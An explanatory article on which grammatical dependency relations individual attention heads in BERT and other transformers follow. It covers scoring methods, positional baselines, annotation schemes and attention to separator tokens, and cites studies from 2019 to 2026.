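# Which linguistic relations attention heads follow in language models, and where they depart from linguists' categories

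## What is an attention head, and how can it be compared with a grammar?

An attention head is one of many small components that move information between the words of a text in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. No head is assigned a grammatical task. Training adjusts the network's numbers until it predicts missing or upcoming words well, and the network learns grammar only as far as that helps its predictions. Yet in a trained model, some attention heads regularly connect the same words a linguist would, such as an object and its verb. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reported several such heads in BERT, an early and much-studied language model from Google, and later researchers have kept using versions of its test.

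The test compares two descriptions of a sentence. One is a table of numbers that an attention head computes, and the other is a diagram of the sentence's grammar that follows a linguist's annotation rules.

### From a sentence to a table of attention weights

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. Most tokens are whole words or punctuation marks, but the tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces. It split about 8% of the words in the newspaper text that Clark and colleagues used. BERT's tokenizer also puts a special marker at the start of the text and a separator at the end. The model then represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the base version of BERT), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. BERT-base has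 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total. Other models have more layers. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) lists 22 for ModernBERT-base, a newer model of BERT's type, and 28 for GPT-J-6B, a text generator.

An attention head computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what sort of token would be relevant to this one, the key encodes what sort of token this one is, and the value holds the information this token can pass on. (These glosses are an aid to memory. Training sets all three, and nobody writes their contents.) To find out how much token *i* should draw on token *j*, the attention head multiplies the query of *i* with the key of *j*, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function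 called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights α, and the weights determine the output *o*:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)} \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The exponential makes every score positive and stretches the differences between them. Dividing by the sum over all *n* tokens makes the weights from token *i* add up to 1. The output for token *i* is a mixture of all the value vectors in proportion to these weights. In the formula given in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), a study of translation models, the attention head also divides each score by the square root of the key vector's dimension before applying softmax. This makes the weights more even without changing which one is largest, and the grammar test uses the largest weight.

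Finally, the layer joins the outputs of its attention heads end to end and multiplies the result by another matrix, which gives each token a single updated vector. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "dog" therefore already carries information from other words. Researchers still label the position "dog" for convenience, but this is a simplification.

For a text of *n* tokens, each attention head produces a table of weights with *n* rows and *n* columns. The row for "dog" shows how much "dog" draws on each token, and "dog" is said to attend to the tokens with large weights. The table is not symmetric because queries and keys come from different matrices. For example, "dog" may give "chased" a weight of 0.7 while "chased" gives "dog" only 0.1. The weights don't include the value vectors, so a token with a large weight may still contribute little to the output.

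### Encoders and decoder-only models

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system with two halves. In the encoder, which processes the source sentence, each position can draw on all positions. In the decoder, which writes the translation, each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. Later developers built models from just one half. BERT is an encoder, while GPT-2, Llama and Qwen are decoder-only models.

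The restriction exists because a text generator has to predict the next word, which does not exist yet when the model is in use. During training the next word is already in the text, and a model that could draw on it would not have to predict anything. The designers therefore mask later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, those tokens get a weight of exactly zero. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) writes the same rule by letting both sums in the formula run only up to the current token.

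In "the dog", a decoder-only model cannot give weight from "the" to "dog", because "dog" comes later. If an attention head links the two words, the link must appear in the row for "dog". English puts determiners before their nouns and, usually, subjects before their verbs and objects after them. With that word order, a head in a decoder-only model can link these pairs only by attending from the noun to its determiner, from the verb to its subject, and from the object to its verb. In an encoder, either word in a pair can attend to the other.

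### Dependency relations

The comparison uses dependency grammar, which describes a sentence by links between pairs of words, without separate units for phrases. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) associates the modern form of this grammar with the French linguist Lucien Tesnière. Each link between words has a governor, a dependent and a label for the relation, such as subject or object. De Marneffe and Manning (2008) use the terms "governor" and "dependent" in *Stanford typed dependencies manual*. Many linguists call the governor the "head" of its phrase, but this sense of "head" is unrelated to attention heads.

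de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Dependencies*, discuss the sentence "the dog chased the cat from the room". Written out in full under their scheme, it looks like this:

| Word | Governor | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| the | dog | determiner |
| dog | chased | subject |
| chased | none | root of the sentence |
| the | cat | determiner |
| cat | chased | object |
| from | room | case marker |
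| the | room | determiner |
| room | chased | oblique modifier |

The links form a tree with the main verb at its root. Every other word has exactly one governor, but a governor can have several dependents, as "chased" does with three. This asymmetry matters for the test because each row of an attention head's table has only one largest weight.

A treebank is a collection of sentences with trees of this kind. Clark and colleagues used the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank, an English corpus. Its annotators marked phrases, which software converts into dependency relations using hand-written patterns. Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks* lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release, and the May 2026 release contains about 2.3 million sentences, according to Universal Dependencies (2026). Some studies do without a treebank. Voita and colleagues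 ran an automatic parser over their sentences and compared the attention heads with its output, which takes less work but lets the parser's mistakes affect the scores.

### Two annotation schemes and the word "on"

There is no single agreed way to draw a dependency tree, and two schemes dominate this literature. A group at Stanford began developing Stanford Dependencies for English in 2005. In 2013, as Stanford NLP's *Stanford Dependencies* recounts, the group joined a wider consortium to work on a successor for all languages, Universal Dependencies (UD). The 2008 manual of the older scheme defines 55 relations, and UD has 37. Some differences are only in name: the direct object has the label "dobj" in one and "obj" in the current version of the other. Prepositions are a different matter. For "I sat on the chair", the two schemes give:

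| Pair | Stanford Dependencies | Universal Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| sat, on | "sat" governs "on" | no link |
| on, chair | "on" governs "chair" | "chair" governs "on" |
| sat, chair | no link | "sat" governs "chair" |
| the, chair | "chair" governs "the" | "chair" governs "the" |

In the older scheme the preposition stands between verb and noun. In UD the verb governs the noun directly and the preposition hangs from the noun as a case marker. (de Marneffe and Manning also describe a "collapsed" variant of the older scheme that joins verb and noun directly and moves the preposition into the label, but the basic version, with the preposition in the middle, is the one that Clark and colleagues scored.)

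This reflects an old disagreement about what makes a word the governor of a phrase. *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (2016) summarises it using the linguist Arnold Zwicky's distinction between the word that fixes the phrase's grammatical role and the word that contributes most to its meaning. In "on the chair", the first is "on", which makes the phrase a prepositional one, and the second is "chair". Universal Dependencies (UD) chooses the second as governor to make languages easier to compare. Finnish, for example, expresses "from the room" with one word, *huoneesta*, whose ending has the same function as the preposition. When "room" depends directly on a verb such as "chased", the English and Finnish trees have the same basic structure. UD's statement of principles, *Syntax*, acknowledges that many versions of dependency grammar prefer the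 opposite. A variant called Surface-Syntactic UD reverses these links, so that prepositions govern their nouns and auxiliaries govern their verbs.

The choice of scheme determines whether an attention head counts as having found a grammatical relation. If a head always connects "on" with "sat", it has found one under Stanford Dependencies but not under UD. The choice also affects how hard the relations are to find. *The Grammar Does the Work* (2026) points out that reversing a link leaves the distance between the two words unchanged, so "on" and "chair" are two words apart under either scheme. But Stanford Dependencies links "sat" to its neighbour "on", whereas UD links it to "chair", three words away, and a rule that uses only position will find the first pair far more easily.

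Some links in a UD tree are hardly grammatical claims. In "apples, pears and plums", the scheme attaches "pears" and "plums" to "apples" because a tree needs a governor, even though the three nouns have equal status. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes many of the relations for coordination, fixed expressions and the like as technical devices for fitting flat structures into a tree. If an attention head doesn't reproduce these relations, that isn't clear evidence that it fails to capture something about English.

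Dependency trees also do not record which expressions refer to the same thing. In "Anna left early because she was tired", "Anna" and "she" can refer to the same person. If they do, they corefer, and "Anna", the earlier expression, is the antecedent of "she". An antecedent may be several sentences back. Annotators mark coreference in separate corpora, and researchers can test attention heads against these by checking whether a pronoun or noun attends most to one of its antecedents.

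### The most-attended-word test

Treebanks annotate words, but models compute weights between tokens, so comparing them first requires merging the pieces of split words. Clark and colleagues sum the weights that go *to* the pieces of a word and average the weights that come *from* them. If a word gives 0.3 to each half of a split word and 0.4 to some whole word, the whole word has the larger weight until the halves are merged, which gives the split word 0.6. Averaging the weights from the pieces keeps each row's total at 1, whereas adding two rows would give a total of 2.

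For each word, the researchers then take the other word that receives the largest attention weight as the attention head's prediction. They ignore the word's weight to itself, since no word governs itself, and its weights to BERT's start marker and separator. Clark and colleagues report that leaving out these two tokens makes little difference to the accuracy of most attention heads. Extracting these predictions involves no training, since the model computes the weights anyway.

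Next comes the comparison with the treebank, one relation at a time. For subjects, the researchers collect every subject link in the corpus and ask how often the attention head's prediction hits the right partner:

$$\text{relation accuracy} = \frac{\text{links where the most-attended word is the right partner}}{\text{all links of that relation in the treebank}}$$

They do this separately for each direction, with the dependent attending to its governor or the governor attending to its dependent. A head may do well in one direction and badly in the other.

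Studies of decoder-only models have had to adapt this step. Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, take each word's most-attended word and accept it if the treebank links the pair, regardless of which word is the governor. For BERT, they count a link as found if either word's largest weight is on the other, which gives each link two chances. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) uses the larger of the two weights between a pair of words as the strength of their connection. In a GPT-2-type model, one of those weights is always zero, so the strength is the weight from the later word to the earlier one. These adaptations are all reasonable, but they mean that percentage scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

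Relation accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because many dependents sit right beside their governors and an attention head could find them by position alone. The positional baseline is the accuracy of a rule that ignores the words and always picks the same relative position. Clark and colleagues try different fixed offsets and report the best one for each relation. For the object of a preposition, as in "on the chair", the best offset is −2, which means that the rule always picks the word two places to the left of the dependent as the governor. This rule is right 34.6% of the time in their newspaper text. For the particle of a phrasal verb, as in "shut down", picking the previous word is right 91.4% of the time, so 90% accuracy from an attention head would not be evidence that it follows the relation. Voita and colleagues call an attention head syntactic only if it beats the most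 frequent position by at least 10%. Sashida and colleagues instead recompute their scores without neighbouring words.

Papers usually report the score of the model's best attention head for each relation. With thousands of links per relation, luck alone cannot produce a very high score. But a larger model has more heads to pick from, which may give it an advantage in comparisons with a smaller one.

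Two further scores describe a whole tree instead of a single relation. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of all words whose governor the method identifies correctly, regardless of the relation's name. This suits attention heads, since their weights carry no labels. Parsers also have a labelled score, which counts a word only if the relation's name is correct too, so it can be lower than the UAS. In *AfriSUD* (2026), a study of treebanks for African languages, a multilingual model often found the right governor for certain relations but gave the link the wrong name. The undirected version, UUAS, is the share of the tree's links that the method finds, regardless of which of the two words is the governor. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* uses UUAS to score a probe, a small classifier trained on the models' internal vectors, and leaves out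 links to punctuation.

A specialised attention head can score very well on its own relation and poorly on UAS. In "the dog chased the cat from the room", seven words have governors, and three of these are determiners. An attention head that got every determiner right and everything else wrong would have a relation accuracy of 100% for determiners and a UAS of 3 out of 7, or 43%. Sashida and colleagues use "UAS" differently, to mean the best relation accuracy that any attention head reaches on a single relation.

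### A worked example with invented numbers

Take "The dog chased the cat" and an imaginary attention head in an encoder. All the scores and weights below are invented. The row for "dog" might start from these scores:

| "dog" attends to | Score | Exponential of the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 2.718 | 0.099 |
| dog | 0 | 1.000 | 0.036 |
| chased | 3 | 20.086 | 0.730 |
| the | 0 | 1.000 | 0.036 |
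| cat | 1 | 2.718 | 0.099 |

The exponentials add up to 27.522, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. A score of 3 against 1 has become a weight of 0.730 against 0.099. The most-attended word of "dog" is "chased". Suppose the other four rows, worked out in the same way, give the following:

| Word | Most-attended word | Governor in the treebank | Relation | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
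| The | dog | dog | determiner | yes |
| dog | chased | chased | subject | yes |
| chased | dog | none | root | not scored |
| the | cat | cat | determiner | yes |
| cat | the | chased | object | no |

When dependents attend to governors, the relation accuracy is 2 out of 2 for determiners, 1 out of 1 for the subject and 0 out of 1 for the object. Three of the four words that have a governor attend most to it, so the UAS is 75%. In the other direction, "chased" attends most to "dog", which is right for the subject but wrong for the object, because a verb has only one most-attended word and can't match both.

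An attention head in a decoder-only model might attend only to the previous word. In "The dog chased the cat", "dog" would attend to "The", "chased" to "dog", "the" to "chased" and "cat" to "the". If we treat each attended word as the governor, all four predictions are wrong and the UAS is zero. If we ignore direction, three of the four pairs are links in the tree, so a head that only tracks word position can still reach a UUAS of 75% on a sentence this short.

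The encoder's attention head has the same problem. It scores 2 out of 2 on determiners, but so does the rule "next word", which also takes "The" to "dog" and "the" to "cat". The rule gets the subject right too. This sentence therefore doesn't show whether the attention head links determiners to their nouns or each word to the next.

Adding an adjective can separate the attention head from the next-word rule. In "The old dog chased the cat", the governor of the first determiner is still "dog", but the next word is "old", so the rule falls to 1 out of 2. If the head gives, for example, 0.65 of the weight from "The" to "dog" and 0.20 to "old", it stays at 2 out of 2 and beats the rule. With those two weights swapped, it also falls to 1 out of 2. (In a decoder-only model, the links from "dog" to "The" and "old" must both come from the row for "dog", which can have only one most-attended word,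 so the head will miss one of them.) Real text has many phrases like "the old dog". In the Wall Street Journal sentences that Clark and colleagues used, the next-word rule finds the governor of a determiner only 51.7% of the time, which leaves an attention head plenty of room to do better.

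## Which grammatical relations do single attention heads in BERT follow?

Clark and colleagues ran the most-attended-word test on all 144 attention heads in BERT-base, using Wall Street Journal sentences annotated with Stanford Dependencies. BERT had learned from 3.3 billion tokens of English, without a treebank, by filling in hidden words and telling whether one passage follows another in the original text.

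Scoring both directions gives 288 scores per relation, and Clark and colleagues report the highest one next to the positional baseline.

### Accuracy and margin for each relation

The table lists the fourteen relations in order of margin over the baseline. In each example the dependent is in italics. "8-10" means attention head 10 in layer 8. The number in brackets is the offset from the dependent to the word the baseline picks, and is negative if that word is to the left.

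| Relation | Example | Attention head | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | sold the *shares* | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 (−2) | 46.8 |
| Determiner | *the* shares | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 (+1) | 42.6 |
| Passive auxiliary | *was* sold | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 (+1) | 42.0 |
| Object of preposition | in the *market* | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 (−2) | 41.7 |
| Clausal complement | said profits *fell* | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 (−2) | 36.4 |
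| Clause marker | *because* profits fell | 8-2 | 50.7 | 14.5 (+2) | 36.2 |
| Possessive | *its* shares | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 (+1) | 32.8 |
| Subject | *profits* fell | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 (+1) | 13.0 |
| Auxiliary | *will* fall | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 (+1) | 9.6 |
| Adverbial modifier | *recently* sold | 7-6 | 48.8 | 40.2 (+1) | 8.6 |
| Particle | shut *down* | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 (−1) | 7.7 |
| Adjectival modifier | *new* shares | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 (+1) | 7.3 |
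| Preposition | fell *in* March | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 (−1) | 4.9 |
| Noun compound | *stock* market | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 (+1) | 0.2 |

A rule that always picks the word two back from a direct object finds the verb in "sold the shares" but not in "sold shares" or "sold the new shares". The rule is right for 40% of objects, while attention head 8-10 is right for 86.8%, so for at least 46.8% of objects the head attends to a verb that is not two words back. No fixed offset could match the head, because the distance between verb and object varies.

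A high accuracy means little when the governor is nearly always in the same place. Attention head 4-10 gets 70.4% of noun compounds right, which looks better than the 58.5% for subjects, but always choosing the next word gets 70.2%. (The attention head and the rule may be right about different compounds, so the near-tie doesn't prove that 4-10 only tracks position. It just gives no reason to think otherwise.)

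The particle score is the highest in the table, but it is harder to interpret because only the 8.6% of particles that do not directly follow their verb, as in "shut the factory down", can show whether the attention head does more than pick the previous word. Attention head 6-7 misses only 0.9% of all particles, so even if every miss is a separated one, it gets almost nine in ten of these right. It therefore does more than pick the previous word, although the evidence comes from a small share of the examples. The attention head for clausal complements has a lower score but a larger gain over the best fixed offset. It is right about half the time, while the offset finds only one in eight governors because their positions vary so much.

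McGee, Zhang and Blank (2026), in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, call an attention head specialised only if it beats the baseline by at least 10 percentage points. Eight of the fourteen relations in Clark and colleagues' table meet that threshold, but the selection of relations is favourable. Nine are included because they are the most common in the treebank, and of these only direct objects, determiners, objects of prepositions and subjects meet the threshold. Clark and colleagues added the other five (possessives, passive auxiliaries, clausal complements, clause markers and particles) because attention heads do well on them. They say that for many relations BERT improves only slightly on the baseline. The possessive score also depends on their decision to accept the ending "'s" as correct where the treebank marks a different word.

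In thirteen of the fourteen relations, the best-scoring head attends from the dependent to its governor. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tree, where each dependent has only one governor, while a governor can have several dependents. The exception is the object of a preposition, where the best-scoring head attends from the preposition to its object. The same explanation fits, because a preposition usually has just one object, which can be found from the single most-attended word.

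All the attention heads in the table are in layers 4 to 9 of BERT's twelve.

### Does choosing the best of 288 scores inflate the result?

The accuracies in the relation table may be partly due to chance. Clark and colleagues describe no separate set of sentences for choosing the attention heads, and they appear to have picked the best score for each relation on the same sentences they used to report accuracy. With 288 scores to pick from (144 heads, each tested in two directions), the best can be high partly by luck. The baseline benefits in the same way, but less, because they also chose the best offset for each relation.

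A rough calculation gives a sense of the possible damage. Suppose that all 288 scores for some relation had a true accuracy of 50%, and that the treebank had 1,000 links of that relation. The standard error of each measured accuracy would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 288 independent measurements lies, on average, nearly three standard errors above the true value, so choosing it would add about 4.5 points. With 10,000 links it would add about 1.4. Real attention heads differ widely in accuracy and few come close to the best one, which should make the effect smaller. Selection can therefore explain the 0.2 points for noun compounds and perhaps part of the other small margins, especially for rare relations. It can't explain 40 points.

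Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on BERT-large, which has 384 attention heads, using a treebank in the Universal Dependencies (UD) scheme. They also chose the best head for each relation on the evaluation sentences. For objects, the best head in the trained network reached 86.4%, compared with 40.5% for the position baseline and 12.9% for the best head in a BERT-large with random initial weights. For determiners, the best head reached 96.3% in the trained network and 12.6% in the untrained one. Both networks had the same number of heads to choose from, so choosing the best one cannot explain the trained network's high scores.

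The cleaner remedy is to choose on one set of sentences and score on another. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, did this with the English BERT-base. They picked attention heads using 1,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, which they had parsed automatically, and then measured accuracy on a separate UD treebank. Here are their results for single attention heads, taking the better of the two directions, with the margins from Clark and colleagues for comparison:

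| Relation | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) | Margin (points) | Margin in Clark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition and its noun | 83.0 | 36.4 | 46.6 | 41.7 |
| Object | 84.9 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 46.8 |
| Determiner | 95.2 | 56.5 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| Auxiliary | 90.9 | 69.2 | 21.7 | 9.6 |
| Subject | 62.7 | 45.8 | 16.9 | 13.0 |
| Adverbial modifier | 62.0 | 48.7 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| Adjectival modifier | 90.6 | 78.3 | 12.3 | 7.3 |
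| Noun compound | 83.2 | 75.8 | 7.4 | 0.2 |

Most of the margins are larger here than in the earlier study, though they should be smaller if selection had inflated the earlier ones. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the texts and annotation schemes differ, and Limisiewicz and colleagues also adjusted the UD annotation of a few constructions to bring it closer to BERT's behaviour. That adjustment raised the scores for subjects in particular. It left the determiner score unchanged and slightly lowered the object score, so the evidence for determiners and objects, which is the strongest in both studies, does not depend on it.

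In the row for prepositions, the preposition attends to the noun in both studies. The two annotation schemes draw this link in opposite directions, so one study counts the pattern as a dependent attending to its governor and the other counts the same pattern as a governor attending to its dependent.

Choosing an attention head takes little annotated text. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that for relations that do not involve whole clauses, 10 sentences were enough to beat the positional baseline on average, and using more than 20 brought only minor gains. For clausal relations, which are rarer, accuracy kept rising as they added sentences, so the risk of choosing a poor head is greater.

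McGee and colleagues repeated the original search on one section of the Penn Treebank, covering 43 relations. For direct objects they report 86.5% against a baseline of 39.8%, almost exactly the 2019 result, and for subjects 60.9% against 46.5%. The best attention heads for these two relations appear to be the same as in 2019, if their numbering starts at 0 instead of 1. For objects of prepositions, a different attention head scored highest, at 82.0%. So the search finds the strong relations reliably, but which attention head scores highest for a relation can depend on details of the procedure. In a supplementary experiment, McGee and colleagues chose attention heads using newly written sentences, separate from their test sentences, and their main results kept the same pattern.

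### No single attention head parses whole sentences

Across all relations, the best attention head (7-6) identifies the governor of 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for a baseline that always chooses the next word. Clark and colleagues conclude that no single attention head does well at syntax overall.

The most-attended-word test might underestimate an attention head, since it treats each word separately and the chosen links need not form a tree. Htut and colleagues therefore also computed a maximum spanning tree for each attention head, the tree connecting all the words with the largest total weight. They supplied the correct root of each sentence, but the resulting trees were still not much better than a chain in which each word attaches to its neighbour. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of research on BERT, also reports that no single attention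 head holds the complete tree.

### Combining all 144 attention heads

If each attention head covers a small part of grammar, a combination could cover much more. Clark and colleagues tested this with a classifier that predicts the governor of each word from the weights of all the attention heads at once:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

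Here *p(i | j)* is the probability that word *i* is the governor of word *j*. For attention head *k*, αᵏ*ᵢⱼ* is the attention weight from the possible governor to the dependent, and αᵏ*ⱼᵢ* is the weight in the opposite direction. The numbers *w* and *u* determine how much each head counts in each direction. Training on annotated sentences sets these 288 numbers and leaves BERT unchanged.

For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that training gives the determiner attention head a *u* of 5. In "the cat slept", this attention head puts 0.90 of the weight from "the" on "cat" and 0.05 on "slept". Multiplying these weights by *u* adds 4.5 to the score of "cat" as the governor of "the" and 0.25 to the score of "slept". If the other attention heads add nothing, the exponential makes "cat" about 70 times as likely as "slept" to be the governor.

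The weakness of this classifier is that *u* is the same for every pair of words. The determiner attention head should count for a lot when the dependent is "the" and for very little when it is "slept", but it has to make do with one compromise value. A second version therefore lets the words themselves decide how much each attention head counts:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} W_k (v_i \oplus v_j)\,\alpha^k_{ij} + U_k (v_i \oplus v_j)\,\alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

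The vectors *v* are GloVe vectors, an older kind of word representation based on which words tend to occur together. Each word has the same GloVe vector in every sentence. The symbol ⊕ means that the two vectors are joined end to end, and *Wₖ* and *Uₖ* turn the result into a weight for attention head *k*.

Clark and colleagues evaluated both versions on the Penn Treebank's development set, which is separate from the training sentences, so the results avoid the selection problem of the relation table.

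| Method | UAS (%) |
|---|---|
| Always the word to the right | 26 |
| Attention weights from a randomly initialised BERT, with word vectors | 30 |
| Word vectors and distance, without BERT | 58 |
| Attention weights alone | 61 |
| Attention weights with word vectors | 77 |

The best single attention head scores 34.5%, while combining the attention weights of many heads raises the score to 61%. Much of the grammatical information is therefore spread across heads. Adding word vectors raises the score by another 16 points.

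The same classifier with the same word vectors gets 30% from the attention weights of a randomly initialised network, but this is a weak control for judging whether BERT's training accounts for the other 47 points of the 77%. The word vectors can only scale the attention weights in the formula. If the untrained weights are roughly equal for all pairs of words, the part of the score that depends on the dependent is the same for every candidate governor and cancels out. The classifier can then learn which words tend to be governors in general, but not which governor suits a particular dependent.

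The more demanding baseline, a small neural network that received word vectors and the distance between the two words but no attention weights, reached 58%. Some attention heads in BERT attend mainly to the next or previous word, so the 77% classifier also has access to position, and part of its success may come from the same simple cues. The 19-point difference is therefore a better estimate of what BERT's attention weights add beyond word identity and distance, but it is still an estimate because the two classifiers are built differently.

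Zheng and Liu (2023), in *What does Chinese BERT learn about syntactic knowledge?*, trained similar classifiers on the attention weights of a Chinese BERT. On two treebanks, classifiers using attention weights alone scored 52% and 54%, and adding word vectors raised both scores to 68%. Classifiers using word vectors with distance instead of attention weights scored about 45%. This is about 23 points lower, a slightly larger gap than in English.

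Both of these classifiers learn from a large annotated corpus, but Limisiewicz and colleagues used far less supervision. They chose up to four attention heads for each relation and direction, averaged their weights, and built a tree from the result. They used the treebank annotation only to choose the attention heads and to supply the root of each test sentence. With 48 different attention heads, they found the right governor for 52.0% of words, compared with only 37.4% when they used a single attention head per relation and direction. A baseline that linked neighbouring words in a chain, also with the correct root, got 35.5%. Combining attention heads therefore improves the trees considerably even without trained weights, though accuracy is still well short of 77%.

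### Comparison with the structural probe

Clark and colleagues also compare their 77% with a score of 80 from a different method. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, ignored the attention weights and examined the vectors that BERT computes for each word. Their probe learns a matrix *B* that transforms these vectors so that distances between them match distances in the tree:

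$$d(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^T \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

The squared distance between two words should equal the number of links on the path between them, which is 1 for a verb and its object and 2 for a verb and the object's determiner. Connecting all the words of a sentence with the smallest total distance then gives a tree. With vectors from layer 7 of BERT-base, 79.8% of the links in these trees were correct.

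Clark and colleagues infer from the similar scores that BERT's vectors contain little grammatical information beyond what is in its attention weights. They warn that the scores are not directly comparable, and the two studies differ enough that the inference is weakly supported. The probe's 80% is an undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), which ignores which word in a pair governs the other. Linking each word to the next already scores 48.9% on that measure, whereas the corresponding rule in the attention study scores 26%, so the probe is graded on a much easier scale. However, the probe uses only one layer of BERT, while the attention classifier uses all twelve as well as GloVe vectors. The training tasks also differ, since the probe has to reproduce the distance between every pair of words and the classifier only has to pick each word's governor.

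### Attention heads in the same layer

Clark and colleagues also asked how similar the 144 attention heads are to one another, without reference to grammar. For each pair, they compared the two sets of attention weights token by token and added up the differences:

$$\text{distance}(H_a, H_b) = \sum_{\text{token}} JS\big(H_a(\text{token}),\, H_b(\text{token})\big)$$

*JS* is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero if both attention heads spread a token's attention in the same way and reaches its maximum if they attend to entirely different tokens. The researchers then plotted the heads as points on a plane so that the distances between points matched these values as closely as possible.

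The attention heads form several clear clusters. Heads in the same cluster often behave in the same recognisable way, and heads from the same layer tend to be close together. Clark and colleagues found this a bit surprising, because earlier work had improved translation models by pushing their heads to behave differently from one another. They suggest that heads may behave alike because of attention dropout, which randomly sets some attention weights to zero during training.

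Two attention heads can be close on this map and still follow different grammatical relations. The best attention heads for direct objects, determiners, subjects and clausal complements are all in layer 8. The measure compares all of an attention head's weight, and in BERT's middle layers a large part of that weight goes to separators. Two attention heads that both put much of their weight on separators will look similar even if the rest of their weight links different words.

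The four researchers returned to these results with John Hewitt, first author on the structural probe paper, in *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision* (Manning, Clark and colleagues, 2020, PNAS). They present the attention heads and the probe as two parts of one argument. They argue that models trained to predict words learn major aspects of sentence structure, not only which words tend to go together, without anyone labelling that structure for them. Linguists had long regarded language models as scientifically uninteresting. The two kinds of evidence support the argument to different degrees. An attention head that links objects to verbs does so with no training on a treebank, and researchers need annotation only to find it. The structural probe's trees come from a matrix trained on annotated sentences, so they show that the structure can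 be recovered from BERT's vectors, which is a weaker claim than that BERT uses it.

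## How much attention goes to neighbouring words, separators and other non-grammatical targets?

The most-attended-word test leaves out BERT's start marker and separators, but in the middle layers these tokens receive most of the attention. Clark and colleagues measured this by running BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages and counting all the attention weights. Each passage was two paragraphs totalling at most 128 tokens, with a separator after each paragraph.

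### Position, separators and broad attention in BERT

Nine of the 144 attention heads mostly track position. Four of them, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half of their attention on the previous token on average. Five others, in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6, do the same with the next token. (Voita and colleagues found positional attention heads in translation models too, along with some that point to rare words.)

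Separators get over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10, although an even spread would give the two separators in a passage only about 1/64, or 1.6%, between them. In the early layers many attention heads focus on the start marker instead, and in the deepest layers on periods and commas. Clark and colleagues suggest that these tokens attract attention because they appear so reliably. Every input contains the start marker and separators, which are never hidden during training, and periods and commas are the most common other tokens apart from "the".

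Some attention heads, mainly in the lower layers, favour no token at all. Clark and colleagues identified them by their entropy, which measures how widely an attention head spreads the weights from token *i*:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

The entropy is 0 if one token gets all the weight and ln *n* if *n* tokens share it equally, so the maximum for 128 tokens is 4.85. The broadest attention heads typically put at most 10% of their weight on any single word, and their output is roughly an average of the whole passage. In the last layer, the start marker also attends broadly, with an entropy of 3.89, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. This is useful because BERT is trained to predict from the start marker's final vector whether the second paragraph really follows the first.

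### The no-op hypothesis

Layers 6 to 10 also contain most of the attention heads with high relation accuracy, including head 8-10, which links objects to their verbs. Clark and colleagues suggest that grammatical attention heads may put so much weight on separators as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing, when a word has no suitable partner. Softmax forces the weights from each token to add up to 1, so an attention head cannot give every token zero.

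In BERT's attention head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to a separator. In "the dog chased the cat", "cat" would attend to "chased", and "the" would attend mainly to the separator because it cannot be an object. Gradients measure how much BERT's prediction error would change if an attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to separators becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small, so slightly more or less of it makes almost no difference to BERT's predictions.

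Clark and colleagues found that separators put more than 90% of their attention on themselves and each other. This suggests that separators don't collect a summary of the passage for other attention heads to use, because separators that did so would be expected to attend to many words.

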